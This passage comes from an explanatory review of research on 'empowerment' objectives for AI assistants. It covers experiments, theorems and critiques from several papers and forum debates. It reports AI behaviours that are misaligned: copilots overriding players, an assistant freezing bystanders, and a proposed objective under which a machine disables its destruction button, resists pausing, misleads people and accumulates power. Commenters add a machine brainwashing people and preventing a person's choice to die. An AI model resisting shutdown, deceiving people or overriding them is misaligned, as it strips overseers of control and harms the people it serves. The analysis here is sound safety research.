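| Variance proxy | 100% | 6.71 |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited next to the block until the trial timed out, which gave the inference method no further clues. An assistant seeking human empowerment would have moved the block, which is why Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. When the person started in a corner, goal inference with every cell as a candidate succeeded in 90% of trials, so its weakness depends a good deal on the layout. It also depends on the inference method, since waiting beside a block strongly hints that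 the goal is under it.

The empowerment assistant needed almost twice as many steps as an assistant that inferred the person's goal from a small, correct set of candidates. It took longer because it helped with every possible goal when the person had only one.

### When variance mistakes noise for control

Computing empowerment was too slow for an assistant that learns while a person plays. Du and colleagues therefore used a proxy: they simulated random actions from each state and took the variance of the final states. The variance of a final position S splits into two parts:

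Var(S) = Var(E[S | A]) + E[Var(S | A)]

The first part is the spread that the actions A produce. The second is the spread that remains when the actions are known, which is noise. If the noise is the same in every state, it adds the same constant to every state's score and does not change their ranking. Du and colleagues state this assumption and warn that the proxy is sensitive to noise that varies between states.

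Suppose a person on firm ground can step to −1 or +1. Their empowerment is one bit, and the variance of their position is 1 if they choose at random. In another place, the wind throws them to −2 or +2 at random, whatever they do, so the variance is 4 but their empowerment is zero. An assistant that used variance as a proxy for empowerment would move the person into the wind.

Variance can also mislead when there is no noise, because it measures how spread out the reachable positions are, not how many there are. Two reachable positions at −2 and +2 have a variance of 4 and give one bit of empowerment. Five evenly spaced positions from −2 to +2 have a variance of 2 but give 2.32 bits.

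The proxy still worked well in a study with 20 people, who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a falling craft to a landing site. A software copilot could override the player's inputs. The copilot was rewarded for landing at the site but was not given its location. One version also received the variance bonus, calculated from ten simulated trajectories per state. After 25 practice rounds, each person played 50 rounds with each version, and the researchers varied which version came first. People landed successfully in 17% of rounds without the bonus (standard deviation 9) and 33% with it (standard deviation 7; p < 0.0001 for the difference).

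Participants also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier, averaging 6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale. They reported more control too (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the bonus made the craft more stable but gave them less control over the side thrusters. When the researchers set c too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

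This is good evidence that the bonus helps people land, but weaker evidence about human empowerment, because the player and copilot steer the same craft. The bonus measures how far that craft could go, regardless of who is steering.

### Learning from observed behaviour

The proxy also needs a simulator that can run trajectories from any state. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn from watching another agent, which they call the leader. They proposed three estimates of the leader's choice:

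- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach within n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, under the leader's actual behaviour.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

In a world without noise, entropic choice equals the mutual information between the leader's actions and its later state, but without the maximization over action distributions that defines channel capacity. With noise, it counts random outcomes as choice, much as variance does. Immediate choice takes even less computation, but it depends heavily on how the leader chooses its actions, so a leader that acts at random scores much higher than one that knows exactly what to do.

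In one test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to stand on the switch when it had a long horizon and put enough weight on the future. In a second test, the apple lay in a dead end that the leader could reach alone. A helper with a short horizon and high weight on the future blocked the entrance, because the dead end offered few choices. A longer horizon prevented this. The researchers also ran the assistant of Du and colleagues with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. It opened the door only at 3 steps and blocked the dead end at 3 and 12, so none of the three horizons worked in both tests.

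In larger environments, Franzmeyer and colleagues used only immediate choice. One environment was a foraging game in which two agents must stand beside an apple together to collect it. A helper rewarded for the leader's choice did about as well as one rewarded for collecting apples. In a game of tag, three helpers rewarded for the leader's choice protected the leader from pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward. The researchers suspect this is because choice changes at every step, while the leader's reward arrives mainly when the leader is caught. In both games, they calculated the leader's choice directly from its policy, so these results do not test whether a helper could estimate that choice by watching the leader.

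Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, kept mutual information but dropped the maximum. Their objective is effective empowerment, added up over time:

E(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

Here π_H and π_R are the behaviour of the human and the assistant, aₜ is the human's action, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. A γ closer to 1 puts more weight on distant states. The assistant learns in a loop:

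1. The human and the assistant act together, and the program stores what happened.
2. Neural networks estimate how much the human's action changed the odds of the state that followed. They learn this by contrasting that state with others, as in Song and colleagues' later work on language models.
3. The assistant receives this estimate as its reward.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant's behaviour, and the loop starts again.

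On the block-moving task with two blocks, the method performed as well as Du and colleagues' assistant but learned more slowly. With more blocks, the older assistant did worse than random movement and the new one did much better. Myers and colleagues then tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A model trained to imitate people played the human's part. The scores are average rewards in three kitchens.

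| Kitchen | Contrastive method | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The contrastive method performed best in all three kitchens, but the methods it was compared with were weak. Random actions matched or beat reward inference in two kitchens and came close in the third. In one run, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. It followed the human's lead even though finishing the other dish might have been quicker.

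The paper also proves a link between effective empowerment and reward:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

J is the average reward the human obtains across many possible reward functions, e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably the human picks better actions. The theorem assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over the states, that every state is reachable, and that the human's probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value. It also requires a long enough horizon, meaning that γ is close enough to 1, but doesn't specify how close.

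Under these assumptions, high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward. This is only a lower bound, so raising empowerment does not have to raise the reward. The average is also over all goals, so it guarantees little for a person with one particular goal. In the proof, the horizon is so long that the current action no longer affects the later state. The two are related only because the human's goal shapes both, so the theorem is less about the influence of individual actions than the word "empowerment" suggests.

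### Writing the predictable part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write too much, and the programmer then has to fix the part based on a wrong guess. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable code and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

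It starts with a finished program, cuts it at a random point and asks a language model how likely the real continuation is. It then selects the longest piece of that continuation for which

−log π̂(text | program so far) < η

where π̂ is the language model's probability and η is a threshold. The assistant trains on exactly that piece. Nobody has to rate its suggestions.

The quantity that Ellis and colleagues compute differs greatly from channel capacity. They begin with effective empowerment, which omits channel capacity's maximum over behaviours. They then reduce the action sequence to a single token, a word or piece of a word, and replace the mutual information between that token and the future text with an upper bound, the token's entropy. They don't know the programmer's token probabilities, so they use a language model's, and they estimate the entropy from the one token that appears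 in the program.

Under this bound, choosing a predictable token can't carry much information about the future, so the programmer loses little by leaving it to the assistant. But the bound doesn't show that unpredictable tokens are important. The wording of a comment, for example, may be hard to predict and still be unimportant. The training also doesn't measure how much influence the programmer has after a suggestion. It relies on the assumption that finishing the predictable part leaves them at a point where their choice matters more.

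The stopping point also may not fall at a real decision, because the threshold applies to the probability of the whole piece. In the study with people, η was 4, which by the paper's formula allows any piece with a probability above about 6%. Twenty tokens that are each 87% likely have a combined probability just below that, so a suggestion can end because of its length alone.

The programs used for training were a language model's attempts at 4,138 competition problems, although the method is meant for text that people wrote. The same model then simulated the programmer on 554 new problems. It solved 17.6% of them with an Empower-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B and 7.0% with the best alternative version.

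In the human study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One was the Empower assistant, and the other was the same model without the Empower training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen people, or 78%, said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. The reported p-value of 0.015 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. There was no clear difference in how relevant people found the two assistants' suggestions. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports the 78% and a 31% higher acceptance rate, but not the simulated results.

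The 31% is a relative increase, from 6.18% of suggestions accepted to 8.08%. The Empower assistant made about 208 suggestions per person and the other assistant about 333, so people accepted roughly 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other. They also deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower, 9.56 compared with 12.91. However, Empower's suggestions were about half as long, averaging 43.6 characters compared with 82.2, so people may have preferred it because it interrupted them less and wrote less. Comparing it with an assistant that made equally short and infrequent suggestions, chosen without regard to predictability, would help show whether choosing predictable text made a difference.

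## Does raising people's empowerment serve them?

The assistants described so far handled small, well-defined tasks. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, proposes human empowerment as the main objective for AI that surpasses people. People disagree about what they ultimately want, but almost any long-term aim is easier to reach with health, wealth, knowledge and influence. This instrumental convergence worries many AI safety researchers, but Cannell argues that it also allows a machine to serve people, whatever their aims, by giving them those means, without needing a detailed model of their values. Values also change, and a machine that locked in a mistaken version of them could do lasting harm.

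Cannell expects any highly capable AI to model itself and other agents, and to plan using some approximation of empowerment. A selfish AI could then be almost identical to an altruistic one, except that it would maximise its own empowerment instead of people's. On this view, most technical objections to the altruistic AI apply equally to the selfish one.

That last step seems too quick. An AI that misjudges its own power will find out when its plans fail, but if it misjudges a person's power, the person bears the loss and the AI may never learn of the mistake. Cannell also concedes that both kinds of AI would start by gathering power for themselves, so they would be hard to tell apart by what they say or do. He suggests testing them in closed simulations and inspecting their internal workings.

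### Objections to Cannell's proposal

Cannell claims that as an agent gives more weight to the distant future, the plan that maximises its power approaches the plan that best serves its actual goals. The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern irreversible choices and don't show this. An agent with a goal will eventually give up options to reach it, which an agent that maximises power has no reason to do.

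Charlie Steiner made a similar objection in the comments on the post. He argued that a machine aiming to make him powerful would oppose his spending that power on anything. It would do even better by persuading him to want power for its own sake, or altering him so that he did, and people who began with very different values would all end up the same.

Cannell replied that the conflict comes from short-term wants, which the machine could learn separately, leaving empowerment to cover the long term. This exception is the reason for the "almost" in his title. He also argued that the machine can't calculate a person's future empowerment without recognising the same person in the future, so it has to preserve their identity. Steiner answered that the machine would still change everything its test of identity did not protect. Cannell accepts that maximising empowerment might strip away some human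 values, though not most of them.

The first reply is a large concession, because a machine that has to learn short-term wants still needs a model of values, as well as a rule for where the short term ends. Another commenter pointed out that a short cutoff makes the machine short-sighted, while a long one means it never lets people spend their money.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked how the formula would distinguish two cases. In one, the machine spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday. In the other, it spends Monday brainwashing the person to want more power, and the person gathers the resources from Tuesday on. Cannell replied that a superhuman AI could create wealth more effectively than any brainwashed human. This may be true, but it means the person is safe only as long as brainwashing is less efficient. Byrnes also argued that people want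 fun, and want not to suffer, as ends in themselves. Cannell thinks much of what people call fun is a form of empowerment.

People may also want less power than they could have. One commenter wanted to be unable to destroy the sun with a typo, and to avoid the corrupting effects of power. A commenter called JenniferRM asked what the machine would do if she decided to die after 500 years of a full life. Cannell said it would not want her to give up, and argued that a fully aligned AI would also prevent suicide, since nearly everyone would rather end their suffering without dying if they could. JenniferRM replied that the problem was much wider, because the machine would resist any choice that left her with less than the maximum power. Cannell's argument about suffering does not address this wider problem, since people often give up options for ordinary reasons, such as having a child or keeping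 a promise.

A proxy can also fail when a machine pushes it to an extreme. A commenter cited the Lunar Lander copilot of Du and colleagues, which hovered instead of landing when empowerment was given too much weight. Cannell replied that the game was too short, and that a safe landing would also maximise empowerment if fuel were limited and the pilot had years to live afterwards. That is a fair defence of this case, but it requires the machine to calculate empowerment far into the future, where the calculation is hardest.

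### Influence over the wrong things

Another commenter imagined a box that encrypts a person's actions and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous influence but no way to use it to get what they wanted. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that empowerment can fail in this way. The paper compares empowerment with goal attainment, the probability that a person would reach a given goal if they pursued it.

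In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot chooses between two interfaces. The first gives the person seven on-off switches unrelated to the goals, and blocks all four goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second interface freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal. They can arrive at one of four goals at any of three steps, or at none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the first interface, which makes every goal unreachable.

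These scores count whole histories. The original definition counts only final states, which gives 6 bits against 2.32 bits, so the ranking is the same. Adding switches can widen the gap without limit.

A designer could fix this example by leaving the switches out of the sensor. But the designer would then need to know which parts of the world matter to the person, and empowerment was attractive mainly because it didn't require that knowledge.

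Mutual information has a related weakness. It measures how well outcomes reveal what the person was trying to do, regardless of whether the person succeeded. Suppose a person pursues one of two goals through an interface that delivers the chosen goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both. A second interface is identical except that it delivers the goal the person didn't choose. With either interface, the outcome carries 0.9 bits of information about the person's goal, but the person succeeds 90% of the time with the first and never with the second.

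Reddy, Levine and Dragan described a practical version of this flaw in 2022. If someone randomly rearranges the keys that control a device, the mutual information between a user's command and the device's next state stays the same. Their remedy assumes that people give noisier commands when the controls are unintuitive. A user who learned the new layout would lose nothing, so the flaw matters most when people have no chance to learn it.

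Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove a guarantee in the other direction. If a person usually attains whichever goal they pursue, their empowerment cannot fall below a certain level, provided that no outcome satisfies two goals at once and all the goals are equally likely. Under these conditions, an observer can usually guess the goal by checking which one came true, so the outcome must carry a minimum amount of information about the goal. The goal can affect the outcome only through the person's actions, so empowerment must be at least as high as that minimum.

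High goal attainment thus guarantees some empowerment, but a person can have high empowerment and still attain none of their goals. So empowerment is more useful as a warning, when it is low, than as a target to raise. For example, a person with four such goals and less than 2 bits of empowerment can't be certain of attaining whichever one they choose.

The two examples are deliberately extreme. The researchers also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and no interface was scrambled. Across these environments, the rank correlation between empowerment and the guaranteed minimum, which rises with goal attainment, averaged 0.58. Empowerment is therefore a reasonable rough guide when the person controls nothing irrelevant, but in real environments people can control many irrelevant things.

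### Effects on bystanders

Even a machine that served its user well could do so at other people's expense. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define bystander disempowerment as

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps discounted. The assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. In the experiments, the reference was an assistant that acted at random.

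The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. Each layout was a 5 × 5 grid containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
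|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only in the last two rows. With goal inference, the most capable assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suspect it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation assumed the bystander would move at random, which may have removed the incentive to freeze them. In other layouts, the assistant stood on the bystander's goal, or left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them didn't help the user.

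These percentages do not estimate how often assistants harm bystanders in general. The generator placed boxes around the user, so there was always someone to free. The definition counts any drop in empowerment, however small, so random variation alone could put an assistant with no real effect near 50%. The 96% is much harder to explain by random variation. The experiments also used a simplified score, which measures how much information one action gives about a position three steps later when everyone otherwise moves at random.

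One possible remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The researchers tested this on a separate set of 110 layouts, in which agents had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's fell significantly. The method also requires someone to decide how much each person counts, and the assistant has to know what every bystander can do.

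### Putting goals back into the formula

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to repair both problems by replacing channel capacity with goal attainment and adding a rule for combining people. Their machine does not guess which goal a person has. It considers a wide range of possible goals and uses a model of how the person would behave in pursuit of each. A person's individual power is

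I = log₂ Σ C(g)^z

where C(g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g, discounted for delay, and z is a number above 1 that rewards reliability. With z = 2, two goals that the person can attain for certain give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give none. In the example with the switches, the useful interface scores 2 bits if delay does not matter. The other scores minus infinity, because no goal is attainable.

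The formula also allows for human error. Suppose the machine offers k options, each leading to a different goal, and the person picks the one they want with probability

e^b / (e^b + k − 1)

where a higher b means a more accurate chooser. Individual power is then log₂ k + z log₂ [ e^b / (e^b + k − 1) ]. The first term grows as the menu gets longer and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives

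k = (e^b − 1)/(z − 1)

For b = 3 and z = 2, this is about 19 options. Channel capacity would keep rising without limit as options were added, since each leads reliably to its own outcome. But with 19 options this person would choose correctly only 53% of the time, compared with 83% with five. Designers who think that is too many mistakes would have to raise z. With z = 3, the best menu has nine or ten options, and the person chooses correctly about 70% of the time.

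Mistakes also give the machine a reason to ask for confirmation. In one example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of the right result by 1%. Asking once raises the discounted probability of the right result from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly.

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over everyone and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with little power. With ξ = 2, if four people have 1 bit each, no gain for three of them can make up for reducing the fourth to zero. If there are four others, raising each of them to just over 2 bits is enough. The protection is therefore strong but not absolute, and someone has to choose ξ. The machine then aggregates P over time and uncertain outcomes in a similar way. It favours actions with high scores without always taking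 the highest, as a precaution against errors in the measure.

Heitzig and Potham analyse small theoretical models and do not test a working system. They acknowledge several side effects:

- The machine would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help.
- It would usually allow people to pause it, but not if they relied on it heavily or were likely to pause it often. In one calculation, it kept the pause button only if the chance of someone pressing it was below about 1 in 11 at each opportunity.
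- It might give people false beliefs about each other if accurate beliefs would make their goals harder to attain.
- It might gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for instance through research that only it can understand.

They say it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase human power as measured by the formula. This defence is weak because a machine with a mistaken model of people would resist correction for the same reason. They propose some safeguards, such as a penalty for misleading people about how others will behave, and call for independent attempts to break the approach.

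The repair also loses part of the appeal of Cannell's proposal, because someone has to list the possible goals and model how people pursue them. The list affects the result; for example, dividing one kind of goal into many variants gives that kind more weight. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a machine could exploit the choice of goals.

### Everyday uses of the word

None of these results applies directly to public statements about empowering people. When OpenAI said in November 2026 that AI should "maximize human empowerment", it used the word in its everyday sense, not to mean channel capacity.

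Research on chatbot use also has its own definitions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs of disempowerment, meaning a risk that the conversation would distort a person's beliefs about reality, lead them to value judgements that were not authentically their own, or prompt them to act against their values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. The study did not measure how many futures a person could bring about. Someone who comes to believe a falsehood may have as many options as before, so channel capacity could stay the same even in a severe case.
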